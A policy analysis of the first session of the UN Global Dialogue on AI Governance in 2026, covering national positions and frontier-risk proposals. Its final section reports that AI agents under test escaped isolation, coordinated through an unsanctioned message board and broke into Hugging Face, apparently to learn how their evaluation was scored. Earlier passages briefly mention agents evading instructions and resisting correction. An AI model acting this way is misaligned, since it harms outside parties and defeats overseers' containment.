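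Governments and organisations can voluntarily present their projects on the AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub. Entries must relate to the four clusters and can include training schemes, technical cooperation, research partnerships and investments. According to the United Nations in Cambodia, contributors can report progress on their entries through 2027, so the Hub remains open between the two sessions.

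The Hub's total of more than 350 entries is weak evidence of results, because it can include projects that their owners would have carried out anyway. Updates are optional, and an organisation whose project has failed has no reason to post one. The UN could make the Hub much more informative before the New York session by publishing how many entries have reported progress.

The UN AI Resource Hub has a confusingly similar name but a different origin. Other parts of the UN built it as part of the UN system's own work on AI, and the UN launched it in Geneva on the second day. The Dialogue provided an audience for the launch, but delegations did not negotiate or commission the Hub there.

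The AI Child Safety Pledge was Guterres's own proposal. It contains three rules for any AI system that a child can reach:

- a company must carry out safety tests designed for children, under independent oversight, before it releases the system;
- it must not allow the system to generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such images;
- when a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

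The first rule would be the most demanding. Children can open most general-purpose chatbots, so a company that followed the wording would have to test nearly all its consumer products in this way and let outsiders check the work. Companies could not always follow the third rule on their own, since some countries have no helpline for a chatbot to call. But Guterres presented the rules as a pledge, which binds only companies that sign it, and he did not name anyone to check whether they comply.

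Governments had gone further that summer at the G7 summit in France. Leaders there made commitments on child safety that included safety by design, systems suited to a user's age and joint measures against AI-generated abuse material, as Tanner and colleagues describe. Only a few governments made these commitments, but they can legislate. In Geneva, Guterres addressed nearly every government, but there was no text for them to adopt. The Co-Chairs' summary in September also includes a passage on children, but it does not repeat the pledge's three rules.

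### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar released their summary on 8 September 2026, nine weeks after the session. In 18 pages, they describe how the process unfolded and where they think it should go next. They also identify four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. In brief:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
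2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to bring different approaches together.

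López and Tammsaar introduce the list with the words "the Co-Chairs observed four areas of emerging convergence", which report views without committing anyone to them. They present the convergence as their own observation and describe it as still "emerging". If they had written "member states agree", any government could have protested that it had agreed to nothing. A government that dislikes the third area can instead treat it as the Co-Chairs' impression.

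The individual points are similarly cautious. Investment is "essential", but the Co-Chairs name no donor, sum or date. Human rights must be "considered", but a company can consider them without changing its product. In the fourth area, participants agreed partly on the need to look for agreement, since one of the purposes of cooperation is "to identify areas of possible convergence".

Readers have tended to make the findings sound firmer. Three weeks after publication, the Center on International Cooperation wrote that the first cycle had identified "areas of broad convergence". Calling the convergence "broad" instead of "emerging" suggests that most governments already agree, not just that they might. The Center is more careful elsewhere, noting that the summary also identifies remaining gaps and arguing that the months before the New York session will decide whether wide participation turns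 into political understanding.

The Co-Chairs' omissions may be the most important thing about the list. It covers AI's implications, capacity-building, human rights and interoperability, which are four of the resolution's seven topics. It leaves out open-source AI, transparency, accountability and human oversight. The cluster on safe AI included both safety and interoperability, but the list mentions safety only in its reference to protecting children, even though most stakeholder groups had put safety first in the consultations.

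Two explanations are plausible. Delegations may have disagreed about safety so much that the Co-Chairs could not honestly report convergence. Or the Co-Chairs may have thought that claiming convergence would annoy a powerful government and make the next session harder. The list does not show which is correct.

The omission could matter in the 2027 consultations on common understandings, where governments must take the summary into account. The summary lists emerging convergence on capacity-building and child protection, but a government that wants a common understanding on the safety of advanced systems will first have to persuade the others that any convergence exists.

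## What do the United States, China, the EU and developing countries want from it?

Any common understanding in 2027 will need the consent of governments that came to Geneva with quite different aims. Their speeches are the best guide to those aims, although ministers with three minutes to speak mostly say what they want other governments to hear.

### The United States

American officials rejected international control of AI well before the Dialogue's first session. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejected all efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated the point at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026.

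Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. In his view, international bureaucracy slows AI adoption, and an obsession with risk gives officials an excuse to centralise power. He also said a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches the largest companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

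Before the Dialogue had held a session, Kratsios named it among the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", but that description doesn't fit the Geneva meeting well. In the United Nations transcript of the second day, most ministers talked about farms, clinics, schools and electricity, and Chile's science minister asked for governance "not born out of fear but out of knowledge". Kratsios's argument about the burden on developing countries is better. Malawi's minister made a similar complaint, saying that his country lacked scale but had to meet "the same high standards" as others. But he drew the opposite conclusion and asked for international investment in energy, computing power and skills.

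The American position softened slightly at the start of June. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He added that officials were discussing the potential benefits of working with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not decided how to proceed, so the headline is a little stronger than what he said. He also spoke of coordinating with "partners", which need not involve the UN.

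#### Was the United States in Geneva?

The United States took part in the first session, although some accounts describe it as absent. The United Nations transcript for 7 July includes a speech by Katie Strickland on behalf of the United States. Tanner and colleagues identify Strickland as a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, and Marianna Richardson, who wrote about the session for the G20 Interfaith Forum, also summarised Strickland's speech.

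The confusion may go back to the launch meeting in September 2025, which Axios called the first Global Dialogue in an article about the American refusal to join global efforts on AI. Later readers could easily have taken the article for an account of the Geneva session.

Tanner and colleagues describe American participation as "at the working level", which seems right. The chair introduced Strickland as a "high-level representative", but she was an adviser, and most of the listed speakers were ministers. Her rank alone doesn't prove a snub, since the EU's speaker was also a senior official rather than a politician.

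Strickland, a White House adviser, did not repeat Kratsios's criticism of the Dialogue. She argued that people will benefit from AI only if they adopt it widely, and that governments can help by using it themselves and by building public trust. On security, she called voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach agile enough to meet new challenges. She told other governments that industry knows the state and direction of AI development intimately and government does not. That does not clearly support her conclusion, because a government that knows less than companies do has a reason to require them to disclose more.

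In Geneva, the United States promoted its approach and invited others to join it, but did not ask the Dialogue to do anything.

#### What it offers instead

The United States would rather help other countries through exports and groups it leads. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a new fund at the World Bank, financing from several American agencies, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers within the Peace Corps. Partner countries' AI companies could also supply parts of the American export packages.

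The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of governments that want secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in late June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. One of them was El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Geneva session. Separately, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on the opportunities of AI. The United States is therefore willing to work with other governments on AI when it can choose the group and shape the agenda.

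Kratsios told governments in New Delhi that American companies would build infrastructure for them and that "it's yours". But the American government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5 model led many Pax Silica signatories to seek assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a July meeting.

### China

China presents itself as a defender of the UN's role. In the discussion on AI divides on 6 July, its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, asked for the UN to remain "the main channel" and for governments to focus on capacity-building, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". He named no country, but he was presumably referring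 to American pressure on governments to avoid Chinese technology.

Kratsios had also promised developing countries sovereignty, which he defined as "owning and using best-in-class technology". Both definitions suit a country with AI products to sell, because a government could meet either one by signing a purchase contract, without training any engineers or regulators.

Jia also advertised a conference in Shanghai later that month in his remarks. On 16 July, nine days after the Geneva session ended, 29 countries signed an agreement there to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims include international cooperation on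 AI and "global governance".

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise correctly noted the lack of Western members, and said there were few African ones. The African founders make up more than a third of the 29, but fewer than one in five African countries. The organisation quickly grew to at least 36 signatories. Fudan University (2026) reports that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the agreement on 31 July.

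#### Does the Shanghai organisation compete with the Dialogue?

On paper, the two efforts complement each other. The Dialogue has no budget for training people or building data centres, so an organisation that did this work would fill a gap. Countries can also take part in both. Ministers from Indonesia and Pakistan spoke in Geneva, and both countries signed in Shanghai the following week. António Guterres attended the signing, which suggests he did not see the organisation as a threat to the UN.

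The Shanghai organisation could rival the Dialogue because China wants it to deal with governance as well as training. Tanner and colleagues think China aims to build "an alternative institutional structure". A permanent organisation with a headquarters can work all year, whereas the Dialogue meets for two days. Its members could agree on standards for testing or data, then present them to the UN as the developing world's position. Some participants in the July meeting also feared that Pax Silica and the organisation together would make AI governance look like a contest between two camps.

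There is little competition for now because the organisation has done little. Participants in the same meeting called the organisation "more of an optics exercise" without clear commitments, and thought China had helped other countries build capacity more through freely available models than through diplomacy. Competition would become likely if the organisation began to write rules. Until then, many governments will probably accept help from both sides. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and the Shanghai organisation in July.

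### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed list of requests, which it set out in its *EU Statement* (2026) at a preparatory meeting in New York on 14 May. Its main request was for a "baseline of shared binding principles and guardrails, notably international human rights law". Human rights treaties already bind the states that have joined them, so the EU was mostly asking governments to accept that these obligations apply to AI, rather than to negotiate a new treaty.

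It went further on checking AI systems, arguing that trust cannot depend on developers' own assessments or voluntary disclosure and that outsiders must be able to audit a system throughout its life. It suggested that governments agree on common methods for audits, certification and the evaluation of high-risk systems, and called this "a concrete and high-value output" for the Dialogue. It also wanted attention to AI agents, the environment, and who profits from systems trained on public data and minority languages.

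The EU objected to grouping human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight, because human rights are legal obligations and the other three are mainly procedures that help enforce them. The Co-Chairs kept the grouping. The EU also asked for informal groups of participants to continue each thematic discussion between the first and second sessions.

In Geneva, the EU put more weight on evidence. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the written version of its speech, calls for "a credible, independent scientific baseline". It warns that without one, countries could enter a race to the bottom in which they pursue technical advances regardless of the consequences. The EU argued that political debate about AI is running ahead of the evidence and that governments are basing major decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive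 pressure. It therefore wants the Panel to be free of outside influence.

The speech delegates heard in the hall was shorter than the written text. The United Nations transcript shows that Roberto Viola, the European Commission official who delivered it, left out the references to the scientific baseline and the race to the bottom, as well as a sentence on the need for "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness" after recent developments in frontier AI. He probably cut them to save time, since he kept a general passage on facts and the Panel. But the sentence on information-sharing was the closest the EU came to a practical proposal on advanced systems, and only people who read the written text would know about it.

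The EU offers its risk-based rules as a model, saying that it intervenes only where a risk is too high or unacceptable. Its example became somewhat less persuasive in the summer of 2026, when it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note. Countries with far fewer regulators can reasonably ask how soon they would be expected to enforce similar obligations.

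### The Group of 77 and other developing countries

The G77 told the Geneva session that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". In its written statement, the G77 proposed four areas of work:

- permanent support for universities, research centres, regulators and other institutions, in place of isolated training courses;
- voluntary financing for AI capacity, as part of AI governance;
- a Dialogue that connects its discussions with partnerships and technical help;
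- closer links between the Panel, the Dialogue and the rest of the UN.

In early 2025, the G77 wanted the Dialogue to lead to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. It now proposes to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain "access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships", and does not list a negotiated text among its aims. The change may be tactical, since the G77 had already lost the argument over negotiations. It also makes the Dialogue easier to assess, because anyone can count funded laboratories or trained regulators.

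The bloc wants more than access to AI. It predicts that the next divide will be over the capacity to develop, govern and adapt the technology. The reason, according to South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), is that developing countries risk long-term dependence on foreign systems, including some that companies have trained on those countries' own data. On this view, neither the American nor the Chinese definition of sovereignty goes far enough.

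Individual ministers were more specific, according to the United Nations transcript. Uganda's minister said that Africa has less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment "an empty promise" and wanted developing countries to help write technical standards. Zimbabwe's minister asked for a global fund, a system for countries to recognise each other's AI ethics standards, and a pledge to make systems interoperable by default. Senegal spoke on behalf of a new international network of training centres, whose members include China, Germany, India, Japan and Kenya.

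Developing countries disagree about rules. Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance", which implies that countries should get help before they are expected to meet international standards. That is fair to a ministry with few specialists, but companies can sell a powerful system in Jakarta before the government has learned to test it, and users may be unprotected until then. Bahrain is more ambitious and is leading early work on a study for a global AI treaty. India's minister called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although the resolution gives it no decision-making power.

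### Who mentions human rights?

In EJIL: Talk!, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns compared written statements and found governments divided over human rights. The statements that left out human rights did not mention "dignity" or "freedom" either. The speeches in the UN transcript of the second day's government plenary allow a rough check on this pattern.

| | Mention human rights | Do not mention human rights |
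|---|---|---|
| Written statements compared by the three authors | EU, Australia, Uruguay | G77, Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, Japan, Türkiye |
| Some speeches on 7 July | India, Indonesia, Ireland, Mozambique, Netherlands, Somalia | Britain, Germany, Italy, Pakistan, Rwanda, Singapore, United States |

The speeches suggest a less clear division than the three authors' examples imply. Four developing countries in the second row mentioned human rights, while Britain, a long-standing supporter of human rights at the UN, did not. Germany's minister aligned himself with the EU statement, so his silence on human rights means little. Strickland spoke of "liberty", the Trump administration's preferred language. The transcript is also automatic and cuts off several speeches that ran over time.

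The G77's omission of human rights is also only partial. The bloc called human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law "essential", and international law includes human rights treaties. It also insisted that countries need concrete support to put these principles into practice. The G77 may be less opposed to rights than worried about unfunded obligations.

Supporters of a rights-based approach are well organised. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, published a joint statement to coincide with the session, calling for AI governance "firmly anchored in international human rights law", according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The coalition includes about a fifth of the UN's members, which is enough to keep human rights on the agenda but far too few to speak for the whole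 Dialogue.

The article also reports that many governments called for some coordination of rules but said very little about where they would work to stop AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security.

### What changed in September 2026

Eleven weeks after Geneva, AI had become a subject for heads of government. Speakers mentioned it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

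The speeches there showed that governments were more worried, but their positions on who should act had hardly moved. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, summarise five of them:

- France's foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together under the UN and build a global system of AI governance.
- Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and to guard against accidents.
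- Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security.
- Kratsios said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press pause.
- Russia's deputy ambassador wanted human control over AI, but with each state deciding on the controls. He said that international dialogue must be between governments and proceed by consensus.

Kratsios also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. This is milder than his words in New Delhi because it accepts that governments may talk. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the meeting as an American rejection of international controls and a Chinese call for shared governance. That summary is accurate but omits the Russian position, which would exclude companies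 and civil society from the conversation and so conflicts with the Dialogue's basic design.

The more important change happened outside the UN, where the United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In July, participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on a specific issue. The deal does not commit either country to anything at the Dialogue, but it shows that the United States can object to global governance and still make practical agreements, even with a rival.

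### Where the positions overlap

Capacity-building is the easiest subject to agree on. The G77 puts it first, as governments generally did in the consultations, and the EU calls it a cornerstone of effective AI governance. China promotes it, and the United States funds a version of it through its export programme. The G77 and Indonesia have also asked for voluntary financing, which makes a text easier to accept. The remaining dispute is over what to fund. American help is tied to American products, while the G77 also wants technology transfer and stronger institutions that could work with any supplier.

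Interoperability is almost as promising, because its supporters say that it does not require identical laws. The Dutch minister told the Geneva session that it "does not mean one rulebook for the world", and Indonesia's minister wanted "interoperability, not uniformity". Kratsios also wants an interoperable AI ecosystem, but without imposed global standards. Governments could start with testing methods. Singapore is working with two international standards bodies on a common way to test generative AI, and the United States has begun an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents. The EU and the United States could both support developing such methods, although the EU would probably want independent auditors to use them and the United States would want their use to remain voluntary.

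Child protection also has wide support. Strickland listed it first among the aims of the law that the Trump administration wants from Congress, and the EU asked for decisive international action on it. Indonesia's minister said that platforms had deactivated 5 million accounts in five months under a rule that keeps children under 16 off high-risk services. Ministers from Iraq and Pakistan also raised the subject. Governments differ on how much to restrict, but they could agree that companies should design and test systems with children in mind.

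Cooperation on incidents is a possible fourth area. Helberg's list of real-world harms included cyber threats and risks to infrastructure, and the EU's written statement mentions both attacks on power grids and information-sharing. The United States and China now have their own deal. The UN setting is the difficulty, because the United States has so far preferred to discuss such matters with countries it chooses.

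Governments are much less likely to agree on binding principles, a rights-based framework for all AI or guaranteed funding. The United States may resist even a modest text, since in 2025 it called consultations on common understandings unnecessary. It could still let other governments adopt the text while dissociating itself from the passages it dislikes, as it did when the Assembly created the Dialogue.

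## Can the Dialogue deal with risks from the most advanced AI?

The Dialogue can help governments agree on how to describe, test and report dangerous behaviour in frontier AI, but it cannot inspect a model, block its release or investigate an accident. The first session barely began the work of reaching agreement. In the 7 July discussion on safe AI, six of the 34 speakers mentioned severe risks from the most advanced systems, and only one made them the main subject.

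### Why it might be the right place

Resolution 79/325 allows the Dialogue to discuss risks from the most advanced AI, because the Dialogue's topics include safe AI and robust human oversight. The first topic covers a model that helps a criminal make a biological weapon, and the second covers an agent that evades its developer's instructions. The Panel has reported on both dangers, so a delegate who raises them can cite scientists whom the General Assembly appointed.

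Frontier AI can also harm countries that had no part in building it. Ghana has no seat at the G7, but if criminals used an American or Chinese model to attack its hospitals, its government could raise the attack at the Dialogue in front of both the United States and China.

Guterres made the most direct request in Geneva, calling for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks. His argument was partly economic. He said that if countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", whereas incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one. He did not say who should write the baselines or by when.

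The next day, Leonardo Cervera Navas of the EU's data protection authority made a similar point using aviation. He said flying is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. But AI has no equivalent of aviation's treaty or of the permanent UN agency that writes technical standards for flying.

### Five objections, and how well the replies hold up

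The Assembly created the Dialogue mainly to support development, and some delegations see frontier risk as a rich country's worry that takes time away from electricity and skills. But a severe accident would also set development back, especially in a country with few specialists to restore a bank or a port after a cyberattack. On 7 July, Pakistan's delegate said that a nation "cannot trust what it cannot assess" and that the capacity to evaluate AI is an integral part of safety. Building that capacity could be the basis of a bargain, because the G77 wants capacity and people worried about frontier AI want more governments to be able to test it. They would still have to agree on how to divide the time in a short programme.

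The Dialogue's scope includes criminal misuse of AI and commercial systems that escape their developers' control, so its exclusion of military AI is a weaker objection than it first appears. The UN Security Council can take up military uses of AI. However, governments treat the strongest models as security assets and may not want to discuss them openly.

Two days a year is very little time for a technology that changes this fast. At the Panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the Geneva and New York sessions. Supporters answer that other bodies can test all year while the Dialogue gives them a common direction. National AI safety institutes already work this way. A Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, described an exercise in which several institutes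 tested language models with the same method, each in different languages, and compared the results. The supporters' answer is convincing about testing but less so about direction, because the resolution makes no one responsible for conveying the Dialogue's conclusions to these institutes.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Developers share their most sensitive test results with few outsiders, and a public meeting of more than 3,000 people is a bad place to explain how a model helped someone design a pathogen or break into a network. But governments don't need the raw results to agree on what developers should test, what they should report and to whom. The CSIRO researcher suggested that trusted organisations could collect evidence from different countries and share the scientific findings while protecting company secrets. This would work only if developers cooperated or a national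 law required them to, because the Dialogue cannot force them.

The last objection is that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the other 191 member states have little to decide. The best answer comes from *The Essential Convergence*, a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* summarises the report's idea of "demand-side governance", in which countries that control large markets, public purchasing, investment or energy supplies can influence how companies deploy advanced AI, even if they don't build it. For example, India could refuse to buy a system that no outsider has tested.

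That power is real, but it begins when a company wants to sell something, so it does little about what happens inside a developer's own laboratory, where some of the most worrying behaviour has appeared. Chatham House similarly judged in August that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, and that it will do most good by helping other countries' rules work together.

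### Three hours on safe AI

The third thematic cluster, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, was the obvious place in Geneva to discuss risks from the most advanced AI. Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora chaired it with Rebecca Finlay, the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. The discussion lasted just under three hours.

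Bogantes Zamora opened with the session's most concrete proposal, which she called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Dialogue, she wanted governments to make progress on five things:

- shared terminology;
- risk classifications that officials can compare across countries;
- consistent documentation of AI systems;
- incident reports that authorities in different countries can exchange and understand;
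- methods for evaluating AI in many languages.

Countries could later recognise each other's tests, audits and certificates. A developer would then not have to repeat the same test in every market, and a small country could rely on a good test done elsewhere.

Two other speakers showed why even the first steps are difficult. An adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates said that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk" AI, so a single model may face strict rules in one country and light ones in another. A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that his firm had tried and failed to use AI to match different rules. "Transparency", for example, means an explainable model in one international standard but evidence such as system logs in the EU's AI Act. Chatham House supports Costa Rica's plan because its parts are technical and not overtly political.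 Documentation fits that description, but classifying a type of model as high-risk can cost a company a great deal of money, so governments will probably argue about it.

Finlay recommended three actions for the following year:

1. Strengthen the independent evidence base by investing in the Panel and connecting it with other safety reports and with national AI safety institutes.
2. Open up the science, with more disclosure by companies and a system of standards and outside evaluators to make sense of it.
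3. Define a shared baseline of good practice and track progress against it in public.

For the most severe risks, she added, governments should take precautionary action on the advice of independent experts. Her plan has the advantage of using existing institutions. In September, Finlay argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks is "already in our hands". But neither she nor Bogantes Zamora told the session who would do the work between the two Dialogues.

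#### What the speakers talked about

The transcript contains substantive remarks by 34 people: the two co-chairs, the UN's technology envoy, ten panellists and 21 speakers from the floor. This total excludes facilitators and panel moderators, and counts each person once. A speaker counts as raising frontier risk if they mentioned severe harm from advanced AI, loss of control over it or the risks of frontier systems, even in a single sentence. One speaker can appear in several rows.

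| Subject | Speakers who raised it (of 34) | In the cluster co-chairs' closing remarks | In the four areas of convergence in the September summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability, common standards or access | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | 7 | Yes | No |
| Frontier risk | 6 | No | No |

The six who raised frontier risk did so in very different ways. Finlay repeated Guterres's request for common baselines, and Britain's minister mentioned the UK AI Security Institute's work on frontier risks. France's delegate said companies were withdrawing models considered too dangerous for anyone to use, and asked for independent evaluation before release. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, recalled the Panel's warning that nothing guarantees agents will follow instructions. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, spent most of its time on agents,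 whose failures could cause severe harm before a human can step in.

Only the International AI Safety Report's lead writer spoke mainly about frontier risk, for a few minutes out of three hours. The writer told delegates that laboratory studies and real incidents now support concerns about this risk, and mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the difficulty of correcting or stopping powerful agents.

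A more generous count would add six speakers, bringing the total to 12, still barely a third of all speakers. One of the six, the director of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, mentioned catastrophic risk only to argue that deepfakes and public doubt about what is real are already doing more widespread harm. The other five discussed how to control AI agents in ordinary use but did not mention severe harm.

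The low figure doesn't prove that delegations were indifferent, since the cluster's full title included "interoperability and compatibility of approaches" and both panels were about that subject. The most important participants were also missing from the speakers' list, which included neither the American nor the Chinese government, nor any leading developer of frontier AI. Aneja and Gupta similarly found that the Dialogue as a whole seldom examined the role of frontier AI companies.

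#### From the discussion to the summary

The session's closing remarks no longer covered frontier risk. Finlay gave five main points and Bogantes Zamora ten, which were meant to inform the Co-Chairs' summary. The points included independent testing, incident reporting and the need for rules that can adapt to more autonomous AI, but neither speaker mentioned biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control.

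The Co-Chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence", as the UN Innovation Network reproduces them, have even less substance. The fourth calls for "inclusive and interoperable approaches", which keeps the general aim of Costa Rica's proposal but none of its five parts. The list does not mention incident reporting, independent testing or frontier systems.

The four areas contain neither of two requests that civil society made in July. The five coalitions behind the Global Network Initiative read-out wanted the summary to take a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI, and to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

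The loss of incident reporting is more surprising, because the idea had support from governments, researchers and campaigners and does not require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. Governments worried about biased welfare software could use the same reporting system as those worried about runaway AI agents.

### Three proposals for using the Dialogue

Others have proposed giving the Dialogue a much larger role in frontier safety, or at least using its meetings to build support for an agreement.

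#### A common framework for testing frontier models

The most detailed plan is in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a brief that New York University's Center on International Cooperation published six months before the Geneva session. It proposes a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes. The first, a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, would give governments common tests, shared categories of risk, thresholds above which developers must disclose information, and basic transparency requirements.

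The plan covered 24 months. In the first six, consultations would identify priorities and governments would endorse the outline of the annexes. Over the next year, experts and governments would discuss the content, with technical briefs from the Panel on evaluation methods and safety thresholds. In the last six months, governments would negotiate a final text and send it to the General Assembly.

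The framework is a sensible answer to Guterres's request for common baselines, but it assumes powers that the UN bodies lack. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Panel as validating safety data, defining evaluation protocols and recommending benchmarks, but the resolution limits it to analysing existing research without recommending policy. Camelli and de Mooij also call the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format" while asking it to prepare a negotiated agreement. Governments could authorise that work separately, but the United States objected even to consultations.

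The timetable has already slipped too. Governments did not endorse any annexes in Geneva. Even if they had, 24 months from January 2026 is January 2028, eight months after the New York session. The brief is more realistic about companies, acknowledging that outsiders need developers' cooperation to get information about individual models or safety data.

A smaller version would be more practical. The national AI safety institutes could draft common tests, the Panel could review the evidence for them, and the Dialogue could let countries without an institute comment. That would leave the most technical work to people who already have some access to models.

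#### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on things AI must never do, or people must never do with it. Maria Ressa announced it at the UN in September 2025, before she joined the Panel, and more than 200 public figures signed. The signatories wanted an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but governments have not reached one with less than a month left.

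A ban is easier to explain than a testing framework, and governments can support it without taking a position on the rest of AI policy. But someone has to decide when a system violates the ban. A ban on AI that "helps" make biological weapons, for example, needs a test that separates dangerous assistance from the biology in a university textbook. Some of the limits the campaign suggests, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, are also outside the Dialogue's civilian remit.

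The term "red lines" has more than one meaning at the UN. The red lines in Guterres's Geneva speech concerned human rights and human responsibility for decisions, so a government could support "red lines" without accepting any limit on frontier models.

A narrow ban has some support from industry. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the Security Council meeting in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could assess frontier AI for themselves. The campaign has a better chance if it starts with one such ban, because a long list gives each government something to reject.

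#### A compact on extreme risks

*The Essential Convergence*, which the Strategic Foresight Group launched in Geneva on 6 July while the Dialogue was meeting, proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The compact would set minimum safeguards against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and against an irreversible loss of human control. The group also identifies offensive cyber capabilities and large-scale manipulation of information as extreme risks. The Free Press Journal reported that the group's proposals include testing before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours.

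The group argues that governments are already moving in this direction and need only connect their existing measures. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives the evidence. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risk, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and the EU and India have issued guidance. In May, the US Treasury secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

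This evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that several governments now worry about the same dangers. That was not obvious a few years ago. But a law, a voluntary framework and a debate in Congress differ greatly in what they require, and a protocol against terrorists does not restrict what either government builds. The compact would still have to turn these worries into a shared duty.

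The launch also shows how separate this debate was from the official programme. It ran from 3:30 to 6:30 p.m., so its first hour and a half overlapped with the Dialogue's clusters on opportunities and AI divides. ICT4Peace reports that the heads of major humanitarian and civil society organisations promised to advance the recommendations. Their support may help the compact gain attention, as similar support did for the campaign against landmines, but the compact will need governments to sponsor it.

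### What could the Dialogue have done about the Hugging Face break-in?

In the same month as the Geneva session, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

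The Dialogue could not have stopped this, because it has no inspectors, emergency contacts or authority over OpenAI. Rules on selling AI would not have helped either, because the agents were still being tested. Only rules on how developers contain their systems during testing could have applied, and governments have not agreed on any through the Dialogue.

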